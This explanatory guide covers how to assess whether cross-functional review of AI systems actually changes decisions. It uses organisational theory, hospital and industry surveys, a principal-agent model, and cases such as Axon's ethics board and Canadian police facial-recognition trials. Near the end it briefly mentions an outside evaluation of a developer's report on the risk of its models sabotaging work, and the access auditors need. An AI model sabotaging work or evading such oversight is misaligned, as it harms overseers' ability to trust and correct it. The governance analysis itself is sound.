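# How to judge whether cross-functional review of an AI system has real influence

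## What cross-functional review is and how it becomes ceremonial

Cross-functional review is the examination of a proposed or running AI system by people from several functions of an organisation, not only those who built it. Engineers, security staff, lawyers, privacy officers, clinicians or underwriters, and the managers who will run the system day to day all look at the same proposal. The decision-maker, the person or body entitled to choose the outcome, then decides what happens to the system. This outcome is called the disposition, and it can be approval, approval with conditions, restriction, delay, a stop, or withdrawal if the system is already in use.

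Many organisations now hold cross-functional reviews of AI systems, but it is hard to tell whether the reviews affect the final decision about a system. The minutes, attendance lists and signatures from a review that changed nothing can look exactly like those from a review that changed a great deal. Board members, auditors, regulators and buyers often see little besides these records.

### Who takes part, and when

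One hospital's launch of a language model inside its patient records shows who can take part in a cross-functional review. According to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, the project team worked out the rules for the tool with medical leadership, the legal department, cybersecurity teams and frontline clinicians. The ethics committee classified the project as a practice study, which let the hospital go live without a formal clinical trial protocol. Physicians from several specialties took part throughout, from choosing the uses to testing the interface, and the team demonstrated the application in a one-hour review session before launch. The medical direction then authorised the launch by a collective decision.

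Each of these people knows something the others don't. The engineer knows which test cases the model failed. The security specialist knows how an outsider could get access to the data, and the lawyer knows which duties the organisation cannot give up by contract. A ward nurse or a claims handler knows what colleagues really do with an alert at the end of a long shift, which isn't in any test set.

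Such knowledge can differ widely even among people who share a purpose. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people in law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support who design and govern AI systems used against human trafficking. Do-Ngoc and Carmel point out that some features of escort advertisements used as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, and that proposed signs of labour trafficking also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. The person who picks the signals sees a technical choice about data, while a support worker may see a risk of surveillance and wrongful suspicion. Unless the two meet while the choice is still open, that concern may never affect the design.

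Timing matters about as much as membership, because reviewers who first see a system after the organisation has signed the contract and trained the staff have fewer realistic options to argue for. People can review a system before anyone builds or buys it, before launch, during use, and after something has gone wrong. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* cites Duke Health, a US hospital system whose oversight framework sets evaluation checkpoints across the whole life of a tool. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a review after failures, adapted from the hospital meeting where clinicians discuss deaths and complications, with a standing group of clinical, informatics, patient safety and operational staff.

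### Eight review boards in 2023

The closest look inside such bodies is now dated. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 practitioners between July and September 2023. Eight worked at organisations with a committee that reviewed algorithms. None of the eight committees was called an "algorithm review board", but all fitted the description.

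| Sector | Who sat on the board | Power over the decision | How the board counted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | None | Not specified |
| Tech | At least one sociotechnical and one technical member | None | Still to be determined |
| Health | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist or director | Majority vote | Approvals; issues caught before deployment |
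| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Unanimous vote | Still to be determined |
| Health | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, with others as needed | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered; reviews; outcomes of reviews |
| Health | Clinicians | None | Not specified |
| Finance | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Consensus | Findings past their due date |
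| Finance | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Consensus | Absence of public failures |

Five boards could approve or stop a system and three could not. They differed just as much in which systems they reviewed. Both finance boards and two of the health boards reviewed every model, while the clinicians on the advisory health board looked at systems in development on request. One finance interviewee said a complex approval took two weeks to a month, and one in health said the full process could take more than a year.

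Nearly all the interviewees with a board had trouble defining its success. Those who kept figures counted reviews, approvals and registered tools, and nobody named a threshold for success. These measures are weak. The number of approvals, for example, rises with the number of proposals, whatever the reviewers do. Counting issues caught before deployment comes closer to measuring influence, but the count includes issues that the decision-maker then ignores.

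Hadley and colleagues nonetheless rank the boards among the more impactful forms of internal governance. They base that ranking on what participants reported and did not follow individual decisions to see what the boards had changed. They also interviewed technical staff rather than leaders, who might have known more about what happened upstream, and they do not claim that their narrow sample represents organisations in general. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees themselves named the tension between profit and responsible practice as a challenge, six named enforcing responsibility, and four brought up governance as marketing or performance.

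### What later surveys counted

Since 2023 the structures have multiplied, at least in hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a US survey from 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, meaning models that produce a risk score or a classification, 66% had a specific committee or task force to evaluate it, and 74% held more than one body or group of people accountable. 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy, 74% had tested at least some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after launch. For all or most models, the figures were 71%, 57% and 58%. About half of the hospitals responded, with one person answering for each, typically the chief information officer. The survey covered who evaluates models and how often, but had no question about what a hospital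 did when a model did badly in an evaluation.

These committees now have more AI to review. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and that hospitals with any AI had it in about nine of 16 listed uses. They expect this pace to make effective governance harder to build. A separate survey of 233 health systems in the second quarter of 2025, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, found that nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some governance, but only 17% of the systems had a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, respondents often said their governance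 groups set data policy, vetted vendors and found new ones. Finding vendors as well as vetting them makes it awkward for a group to refuse one.

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with six officials at six German federal, state and municipal agencies. Only one official could point to an AI-specific body with formal authority. Officers responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, whose roles long predate the current wave of AI, had considerable power, including vetoes over projects. The officials also reported that governance is generally well established only where the law requires it, and that agencies don't generally treat it as a continuing task after approval. Six interviews are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that judging an organisation by whether it has a committee with "AI" in its name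 could be misleading, since the data protection office may hold the veto.

### Why organisations keep reviews that change nothing

The standard explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which began from a conflict in the sociology of the time. Theorists held that organisations set up offices, programmes and procedures to coordinate work, but field researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions were not implemented, and inspection was too vague to coordinate anything.

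Meyer and Rowan argued that formal structures also give an organisation legitimacy. Laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' notions of prudence define which structures a proper organisation should have. An organisation that adopts them gains trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve its work. But because these structures are general, they conflict with the demands of particular work. Managers who checked closely whether the work followed the structure would mostly document inconsistencies. Organisations therefore let their formal structure separate from what they actually do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

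Meyer and Rowan list several signs of decoupling that people who have sat on review committees would recognise. Managers delegate the work to professionals and stop looking at it. Goals become vague (hospitals, in their example, "treat, not cure, patients"), and performance data disappear from view. Inspection continues as a ceremony. Funders and regulators cooperate because they also prefer not to look too hard. Meyer and Rowan insist that none of this need be fraud. People act in good faith and assume that their colleagues do too, and that assumption keeps a decoupled organisation running.

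They expected decoupling above all where outputs are hard to appraise, and the review of AI systems fits that description well. When review succeeds, a harm does not happen, and one of the practitioners who spoke to Hadley and colleagues complained that this kind of success is invisible. Still, the 1977 article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, many from schools and hospitals. It gives a reason why ceremonial review of AI could be common but does not estimate how common it is.

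Later research refined this idea. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some responses were deliberate, and others emerged from uncoordinated local units. An assessor who looks only for bad intent will miss the second kind. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, drew attention to a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. A review board can meet every month, read every document its charter lists, and have no effect on what the organisation launches. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies this point to corporate responsibility programmes, where researchers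 have to move from studying whether companies carry out an activity to studying its effects outside the company.

Recent writing applies this argument to AI, with uneven support. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, describes organisations that have real review structures and may be sincere in their ethical commitments, but that put quick deployment ahead of review under competitive pressure. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that growing regulation itself adds symbolic structures, such as advisory committees without a veto, faster than it adds control, though it leaves this for others to test.

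### What the rules require

If legitimacy is part of the motive, it matters whether regulators and accreditors treat a review as legitimate because it takes place or because it has an effect. Three current American texts emphasize that a review takes place more than that it has an effect.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, for states to issue in their own name. Under it, insurers should keep a written programme for their AI systems and consider a committee from units such as underwriting, claims, actuarial work, data science, compliance and law. The bulletin also covers the independence of decision-makers and routes of escalation, so its drafters plainly considered whether reviewers would have influence. However, an examiner can readily check only the programme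 and its paperwork.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued voluntary guidance for hospitals in September 2025. They recommend that hospitals monitor AI tools after launch and set up a formal governance structure with a mix of expertise. Here too, a hospital could have the recommended structure without ever having refused or restricted a tool.

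Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies in April 2025, comes closest to requiring that review have an effect. Under it, the larger agencies must convene a governance board of senior officials, which again only ensures that a review body exists. For "high-impact" uses, the memorandum also sets minimum practices, including testing before deployment and an impact assessment, and an agency that does not meet them must stop using the system unless it has a waiver. But this rule applies when a practice is missing, so it may not cover an agency that completes the assessment and disregards what the reviewers wrote in it.

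Guidance for individual hospitals can be more exact about who decides. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* gives British NHS providers a checklist of the functions the clinical lead should consult before launch, from the clinical safety officer to information governance. It leaves the final decision to the provider's existing governance structures and refers unresolved disagreements to clinical safety or digital governance groups. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* would give its review body operational independence from developers and vendors, explicit authority to assign and track corrective actions, and a defined threshold for escalation. Reviewers could have an effect under these terms, but both documents are nonbinding proposals from researchers.

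### When a review is ceremonial

A review is ceremonial if the outcome would have been the same whatever the reviewers had found. This test considers every finding that a competent review of the system might have produced, from "no problems" to "it fails on a third of patients", with the system, deadline, budget and people held fixed. If any of those findings would have led to a different outcome, the review had at least some influence.

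A review can be ceremonial in this sense even when everyone involved is sincere, many functions take part and they spend many hours on it. It can also be only partly ceremonial. For example, reviewers might have been able to get an extra warning added to the screen but not to change the launch date. An assessor should say which decisions the reviewers could influence.

An unchanged approval can therefore follow a real review. The reviewers may have looked hard and found nothing that called for a change, though a bad finding would have stopped the launch. Or the builders may have fixed the system before submitting it because they knew what the reviewers would object to. In both cases the file shows a proposal approved without changes. A single approval gives the value of *D* for only one set of findings, which is not enough to tell whether *D* is constant. To determine that, an assessor needs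 cases in which the findings were bad, or good evidence of what the decision-maker would have done with a bad finding.

Under this definition, an influential review can still be wrong. Reviewers can stop a system that would have helped people, or insist on a safeguard against a minor risk while letting a serious one through. A review has influence if its findings made a difference to the decision, so evidence of influence doesn't show whether those findings were sound.

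Nobody can rerun a decision with different findings, so the assessment has to rest on indirect evidence. Two conditions make influence possible. Reviewers need authority, on paper and in practice, either to decide or to oblige the decision-maker to answer them. They also need access to the system, the data and the people who know its faults, early enough to use what they learn. Five tests then bear on whether influence occurred:

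1. Knowledge of a material risk reached the decision-maker before the decision.
2. Someone raised a specific, informed objection that the proposer had to answer with reasons or evidence, which US bank guidance on models has called effective challenge.
3. The review changed the disposition, or there is good evidence that worse findings would have changed it.
4. The findings and conditions kept their force when the system passed to other teams, suppliers and customers.
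5. An outsider can reconstruct, from records made at the time, what people proposed, knew, disputed and decided, and why.

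## Finding the decisions under review and who could make them

All five tests apply to particular decisions, so an assessor first needs a list of decisions to examine. The review committee's minutes can supply part of the list, but they cover only the systems that somebody brought to the committee. If people can launch a system without going to the committee, the review has little influence, however carefully the committee examines the proposals it receives.

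Police in Western Australia began a live trial of facial recognition from a marked van in June 2026 without consulting the state's privacy commissioner (McConvey, *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*, 2026). An assessor who worked only from the commissioner's consultations would have missed the trial.

### Listing the decisions

The list should start from what the organisation runs, buys and releases. An inventory of systems includes only what people have registered. Contracts, invoices and renewals show tools from outside suppliers, and release logs show what the organisation's own engineers have put into use.

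None of these sources is likely to be complete. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Several said it was hard to collect basic information about their company's models. Documentation was often incomplete, and sometimes the original developers had left and nobody understood a model from end to end.

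Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of how many systems are missing from both. Suppose the inventory includes 80 systems, the purchase records include 50, and 40 appear in both. The inventory includes 40 of the 50 purchased systems, or 80%. If it includes the same share of all systems, the organisation has about 100. The two lists together include 90, so about ten systems are missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because a large official purchase is more likely to appear on both lists than a free tool that one team adopted by itself.

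Release logs leave out proposals that never launched. Some of these may have been dropped because reviewers objected, and an assessor who misses those will underestimate the review's influence. Cancelled contracts, rejected budget requests, closed project tickets and the committee's minutes can help to find them, though the minutes shouldn't be the only source. A single system can appear several times in the list of decisions, because buying it, piloting it, launching it and extending it to new users are separate decisions.

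### Drawing the sample

Few assessors can study every decision in depth. If the organisation picks the cases, it will tend to offer the ones in which review worked, so the assessor should number the list and draw from it at random.

The assessor should add the highest-risk decisions to the random sample by hand, because the sample may miss them. If ten of 200 decisions could seriously injure someone, a random sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. The assessor should report the hand-picked decisions separately, because they can't be used to estimate how often review changes decisions in general.

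Suppose an assessor draws 20 reviews at random and finds that none of them changed anything. It is tempting to conclude that the reviews never do. But if reviews change a share *p* of decisions, the chance of finding no change in *n* randomly drawn reviews is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

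For 20 reviews with no changed decisions, *p* is about 14%. If reviews changed one decision in seven, a sample of 20 would still miss every change about one time in 20. With only ten reviews, the bound is 26%, which rules out very little. It falls to about 5% with 60 reviews and about 3% with 100.

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of a long list. If the organisation held only 40 reviews and the assessor read 20 of them, then by the same reasoning at most four of the 40, or 10%, could have changed a decision. The formula also works for skipped reviews. If all 20 randomly drawn systems went through review, up to 14% of the organisation's systems could still have gone unreviewed.

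A low bound shows that changes are rare, but not whether the reviews are ceremonial or the builders had anticipated the reviewers' objections. To find out, the assessor has to examine individual cases and should begin with their dates.

### When the organisation committed itself

A review can finish before launch and still come too late to affect the decision. For each sampled decision, the assessor should find the date of commitment, when the decision became hard to reverse, for example because the organisation had signed a contract, paid money it could not recover, announced a launch or switched off the old system. The assessor should then compare that date with the date the reviewers delivered their findings, because a first meeting before commitment is of little use if the findings arrive after it.

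*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models who controls decisions in a hierarchy, and one version of the model shows what a late review can still do. In that version, a superior can stop a project only after it has started, and does so only if the gain is larger than the loss from stopping. If leaving a contract costs $400,000, for example, a decision-maker who weighs only money will tolerate any fault expected to cost less than that, including faults that would have been worth avoiding before signing. Aghion and Tirole also observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it.

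Three cases from Canada show how far apart the two dates can be. The first concerns Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. According to Mondaq's *What The OPC's Grok Decision Means For Your Organization*, xAI launched it in July 2025 and completed the privacy impact assessment in March 2026, about eight months later. An assessment completed then could not have affected the decision to launch. By March, users had made millions of sexualised images of real people without their consent. The federal privacy commissioner had opened his investigation on 15 January 2026, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

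Edmonton police announced a trial of body cameras with facial recognition at 9:45 a.m. on Tuesday 2 December 2025, in Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Alberta's privacy commissioner received the privacy assessment that afternoon, according to a statement by her office that Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes from the local press. By Wednesday, 50 officers had the cameras. The trial was due to run until the end of December, and the commissioner warned that it could end before her review did.

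Ottawa's police left more room to stop a project after review. Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026) describes a project costing about C$1.26 million over five years, of which the police pay only a C$150,000 deposit in 2026. The legal reviews, the privacy assessment and a review of AI governance all fall in the first phase, which the police board approved in June. The police have therefore committed only about 12% of the total before the reviews. An assessor would still want to read the contract to check whether the police can leave without paying the rest.

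### Who could approve, stop and override

For each case, the assessor also needs the names of the people who could approve the system, stop it, or override the reviewers by proceeding despite their recorded objection. Charters, policies and contracts set out this formal authority. Asking when someone last used each power is a useful check, because a power to stop launches that nobody has used in five years may not exist in practice.

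The documents should also state what happens when reviewers don't respond. This was the central question in the Edmonton dispute. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, the police told reporters that the regulations require them to submit an assessment, but that the text "does not specify a need to await feedback". The commissioner replied that the law has no exception for pilots, which must go through the same process. On the police's reading, a reviewer who needs more time cannot delay the launch. An organisation with the same gap in its own rules can comply by sending reviewers a document and launching before they respond.

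Control over money and time matters as much as the right to sign off. The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues describe in detail reviewers who controlled neither money nor time. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, and the companies may have changed in the three years since, but an assessor can still look for the mechanisms they describe.

One applied scientist, who joined the work on a major launch three months before release, recalled the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Other participants had far more say over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One team got a fairness measure built into the company's standard testing platform, but a participant said this didn't ensure that people would act on it. Unlike a measurement, a fix can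 disrupt plans by delaying a launch or removing a feature.

Product teams also set the schedule. They planned their goals over periods of two weeks to three months, and work left out of those goals was repeatedly delayed. One product manager on the ethics side said teams sometimes kept release dates secret, which made it hard to raise a problem in time. Budgets were also insecure. Several participants had lost their jobs in layoffs, and one was continuing a dismissed colleague's work as an informal volunteer.

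Law was the participants' strongest means of influence. One said that a single lawyer who calls something a regulatory requirement can override any amount of executive disagreement. Reviewers therefore presented ethical concerns as legal ones where they could. Concerns with no legal risk rarely led to action if addressing them would hurt the product.

At companies with required release reviews, however, some participants said that senior leaders read the documents closely and flagged results that looked cherry-picked. Many participants thought product managers should make the final decision, and saw their own job as supplying good information. Ahlawat and colleagues did not recruit legal or policy teams, and participants often admitted that they knew little about how product teams made decisions, so some of the participants' work may have had effects they never saw.

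### Why the person who signs may not decide

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. Their model explains how an approver can have full formal authority but little real control.

In the model, an approver has formal authority, and a product team looks for possible projects and recommends one. At first neither knows which projects are good, but each can make an effort to find out. The approver succeeds with probability *E* and the team with probability *e*.

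The two parties may want different things. The approver's favourite project is worth *B* to the approver and, on average, *βb* to the team. The team's favourite is worth *b* to the team and, on average, *αB* to the approver. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the two parties' interests agree. If *α* is 0.9, the approver loses, on average, only a tenth of *B* when the team's favourite is chosen over its own.

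What happens depends on who has learned the merits:

- If the approver has, the approver's favourite goes ahead, whatever the team proposed. The probability is *E*.
- If only the team has, the approver accepts its proposal, because *αB* is better than nothing and an uninformed choice could turn out worse. The probability is (1 − *E*)*e*.
- If neither has, nothing goes ahead. The probability is (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*).

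Weighting the gains by these probabilities, and subtracting the costs of effort *g*, gives the payoffs of the approver (*P*) and the team (*A*):

*u*_P = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*_P(*E*)

*u*_A = *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*_A(*e*)

Suppose that the approver learns a project's merits in 10% of cases and the team in 80%. The approver then decides in 10% of cases, the team's proposal decides in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and nothing goes ahead in the remaining 18%. The approver signs every approval, but the team chose 88% of the projects that go ahead.

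Review can raise *E*. If reviewers find out what a system does and tell the approver, the approver can make a real choice more often. But Aghion and Tirole show that reviewing everything as closely as possible has a drawback.

The team puts in effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. In the model, this point satisfies

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*_A′(*e*)

The left side is the team's reward for learning the merits. It shrinks as *E* grows, because the team gains nothing from what it knows when the approver will overrule it anyway. Closer oversight therefore makes the team search less hard for good projects.

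The next table shows the size of this effect if the team's cost of effort rises with the square of *e*, so that *e* is proportional to 1 − *E*. The last two rows leave out the cost of the approver's effort.

| | Light oversight (*E* = 0.1) | Close oversight (*E* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Team learns the merits | 80% | 44% |
| Approver decides | 10% | 50% |
| Team's proposal decides | 72% | 22% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 18% | 28% |
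| Approver's expected gain if *α* = 0.9 | 0.75*B* | 0.70*B* |
| Approver's expected gain if *α* = 0.5 | 0.46*B* | 0.61*B* |

Close oversight helps an approver whose interests only half match the proposer's, but leaves the approver slightly worse off when their interests match closely. So the case for intensive review is strongest where a product team gains from a launch and other people bear the risk.

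An organisation can use this argument against review only so far, because the initiative effect concerns the search for good projects, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with embezzlement or tax evasion, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Checking that a team ran a required safety test is closer to checking for tax evasion.

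The basic model also assumes that the team's favourite project never leaves the approver worse off than doing nothing, which is strange for a system that might injure people. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a project that would cause a loss. If the team can produce evidence the approver can verify, the approver can refuse to sign until that evidence rules out the harmful project. An approver who knows little about a system can therefore still control the decision by demanding proof on the points that matter most.

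An assessor can also check for signs of lost control that follow from the model. An approver with 40 systems on the agenda has less time for each, so *E* falls. Urgency also shortens the investigation, so a team may gain by submitting a proposal late if the approver would dislike it. The team also has a reason to withhold what it knows, because it benefits from a better-informed approver only if *β* is greater than *e*. In the example with light oversight, the approver's favourite would have to give the team more than 80% of what the team's own favourite would.

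To measure real authority, Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, asking whose interests the decisions serve, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. They warn that the count needs correcting, because people don't propose what they expect to be overruled. Their argument is theoretical, supported by business history and casual observation, and they leave it for others to test. They don't estimate *E* for any real review. An assessor can get some idea of it by asking approvers, case by case, what they knew about the system when they signed.

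### Advisory, conditional and veto powers

Reviewers can have three kinds of formal power. An organisation may give different powers to different functions, or give one function a veto over one kind of risk and only the right to comment on the others.

| Power | If reviewers object | If reviewers are silent | Evidence that the power is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The decision-maker may go ahead | The decision-maker may go ahead | The organisation followed advice that cost it something |
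| Conditional | The launch waits until the team meets the condition | The launch goes ahead without conditions, unless the rules require a reply | A launch waited, and someone other than the proposer confirmed that the team had met the condition |
| Veto | The launch stops, unless someone has the right to override | The rules must state whether silence counts as consent | Reviewers used the veto, and any override has a name and reasons attached |

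Advisers can get results, but perhaps mostly on points that the proposer doesn't mind conceding. After the Grok investigation, the Canadian commissioner recommended that xAI suspend the image generator until it could demonstrate safeguards. The companies refused but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits. "I can't force them to do it," the commissioner said, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. He can't impose fines or order a suspension himself, and going to court is slow and expensive.

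A dispute inside one of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied ended in much the same way. An ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system but kept the disputed function, which it saw as an exciting feature to sell. An assessor who counted accepted recommendations would have scored this as a success for the reviewers, so it is better to check what happened to the recommendation that would have required the company to give up the most.

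Conditional power fits many AI systems because reviewers often want a system changed rather than stopped. The reviewers set conditions that must be met for their approval to hold. At the companies with established release reviews in the same interviews, teams had to make essential changes before launch, while fixes that took longer got a lower priority. If the product team decides which changes are essential, the reviewers are only advising in practice.

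A veto is formally the strongest power, but a person who has one and doesn't understand the system will usually approve the proposal, as the uninformed approver does in the model.

### Axon and its ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside board to advise it on AI ethics. The board had no formal power to stop a product. In the *Policing Project's Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members (2022)*, nine of its members still credited the board with real influence in its early years, citing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

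In spring 2022 the board considered a narrow pilot in which police would use a drone armed with a Taser when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board had spent about a year on the proposal, according to the flyingpenguin blog post *Ethics Shock*, which draws on reporting by the news site Protocol. It voted 8–4 against the pilot. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need, and they began writing a public report.

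On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones, linked to live-streaming surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. According to the same blog, the board had two days' notice. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, later said in The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without the consultation that the board's operating principles required.

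MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June and that Axon halted the plan. Smith had rejected the charge that the company was exploiting the shootings. He believed the drone could save lives and said the idea belonged in the public discussion about school safety.

Axon was free to reject the board's advice, and the members accepted that when they joined. They objected that the company had bypassed its duty to consult them. Breaching that duty carried no penalty, so the members could only put pressure on Axon by resigning publicly. Axon halted the plan within four days of announcing it, which shows that an announcement need not be final. But the dispute became public, and the company lost most of its board. The timing doesn't show how much the resignations contributed to the reversal and how much the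 wider criticism did.

An organisation may later depart from advice it once followed. Axon dropped facial recognition in 2019, after the board concluded that it was too flawed and biased for body cameras. In December 2025, Edmonton's police began testing Axon cameras that use it. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", according to the Daily Herald, and says that the technology has become much more accurate. Friedman told the same reporters that he worried about the lack of public debate and expert vetting. New evidence can justify departing from old advice, but an assessor should find out whether anyone showed that evidence to reviewers before the organisation changed course.

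### Whether many vetoes paralyse an organisation

A veto is harder to ignore than advice, but *Stanford Law School's A Paralysis Prescription* argues against giving one to every function. The essay criticizes a consultancy's white paper that recommends at least seven committees or oversight structures for generative AI, and calls the result a "veto chain" in which any single objection stops progress. It also argues that nobody is responsible for a decision that seven committees have reviewed, and that each committee assumes the others have looked properly.

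The essay bases its argument on how often committees meet, not on measured approval times, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose a proposal has to pass four committees in turn, each of which meets monthly and decides at the first meeting after it receives the proposal. The average wait is half a month per committee, or two months in total. If the committees meet quarterly, the average total is six months.

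Errors also add up. If each of seven bodies wrongly blocks one sound proposal in 20, and their errors are independent, only 0.95^7, or about 70%, of sound proposals survive. The same seven bodies can still miss dangerous proposals. If each catches only one in ten because it relies on the others, 48% pass all seven. A single attentive body that caught 60% would let fewer through. But if each of the seven caught half, fewer than 1% would pass. Several vetoes can therefore give strong protection if each holder reviews proposals carefully.

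Aghion and Tirole argue that when several superiors share the same interest, each has less reason to investigate, since the others may do it. When their interests differ, each has more reason to become informed, and a veto becomes more likely. This is a reason to prefer a security veto and a clinical veto to two general committees with overlapping members.

Defenders of strong review have three main replies to the charge of paralysis. The first is to sort systems by risk and keep the slow process for the dangerous ones. Stanford Law School's essay itself accepts that deliberate friction may suit health care or finance. Aghion and Tirole support the same policy with a theoretical argument that a superior who becomes known for intervening only in important matters keeps control of those and preserves the team's initiative elsewhere. The danger is that the proposer chooses the risk tier, so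 an assessor should include low-tier systems in the random sample and check whether they belong in that tier.

Another way to reduce delay is to give reviewers a fixed time to respond and have the functions work in parallel. With four monthly committees, this cuts the average wait from two months to a little over three weeks. But there must be a rule for what happens when a deadline passes. If silence counts as consent, a proposer can get approval by submitting an incomplete file and waiting. It is safer to start the response period only when the file is complete, and to refer the decision to a named senior person if reviewers miss the deadline on a high-risk system.

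The third reply is to appoint one accountable owner who hears from every function, makes the decision, and signs any override. This answers the complaint that seven committees leave nobody responsible, but it also makes the review depend on one person's incentives. If the owner's bonus depends on the launch date, the organisation has in effect handed the decision back to the product team. These replies are plausible, but they rest more on reasoning than on measured results, so an assessor should check how they work in the organisation under review. The assessor can start by asking several people separately who could have stopped the last launch. If they give different names, the organisation doesn't yet have a single owner.

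## What reviewers can see and whether they can speak freely

Reviewers can give an approver real authority only if the organisation lets them examine the system closely enough, and if reporting a bad result doesn't put their jobs at risk.

### Five levels of access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need more than the ability to send inputs to an AI system and read its outputs, and should also have access to the model's inner workings and the documents, code and data from its development. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Casper, treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate things a company can grant or withhold, and observe that outside evaluators often get little of any of them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate"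 access but does not define the term.

Reviewers inside a hospital or a bank often start with much less access than Casper and colleagues had in mind, perhaps only a summary. The table sets out five levels of access to a hypothetical model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each row adds to the one above.

| What reviewers get | A risk this can reveal | A risk this can't reveal |
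|---|---|---|
| A summary | The builders never tested the model at night | A bad result that the author left out |
| The full documents | The model misses nearly half the cases in children | A fault that nobody tested for |
| Use of the system itself | A blank field in the patient's record switches the warning off | A fault too rare to turn up in a few dozen trials |
| Logs, data and staff | Nurses dismiss most of the warnings | Failure in conditions that haven't occurred yet |
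| The right to commission new tests | Warnings stop when the laboratory's computers go down | Harm in settings unlike the tests |

An average can hide the result for children even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose the test set has 1,000 patients with sepsis, of whom 950 are adults and 50 are children. If the model catches 874 of the adults (92%) and 26 of the children (52%), it catches 900 in all, and the 90% detection rate in the summary is accurate. Reviewers with the full documents can find the separate rates for adults and children, provided that somebody calculated them.

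Reviewers who use the system directly find faults that occur often. But if a fault affects one case in 1,000, a reviewer who tries 100 cases has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A log of 10,000 real cases would contain about ten examples, though someone still has to recognise them as faults.

Staff can help reviewers notice what they haven't been shown. "They tell you what you're missing," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a 2025 report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

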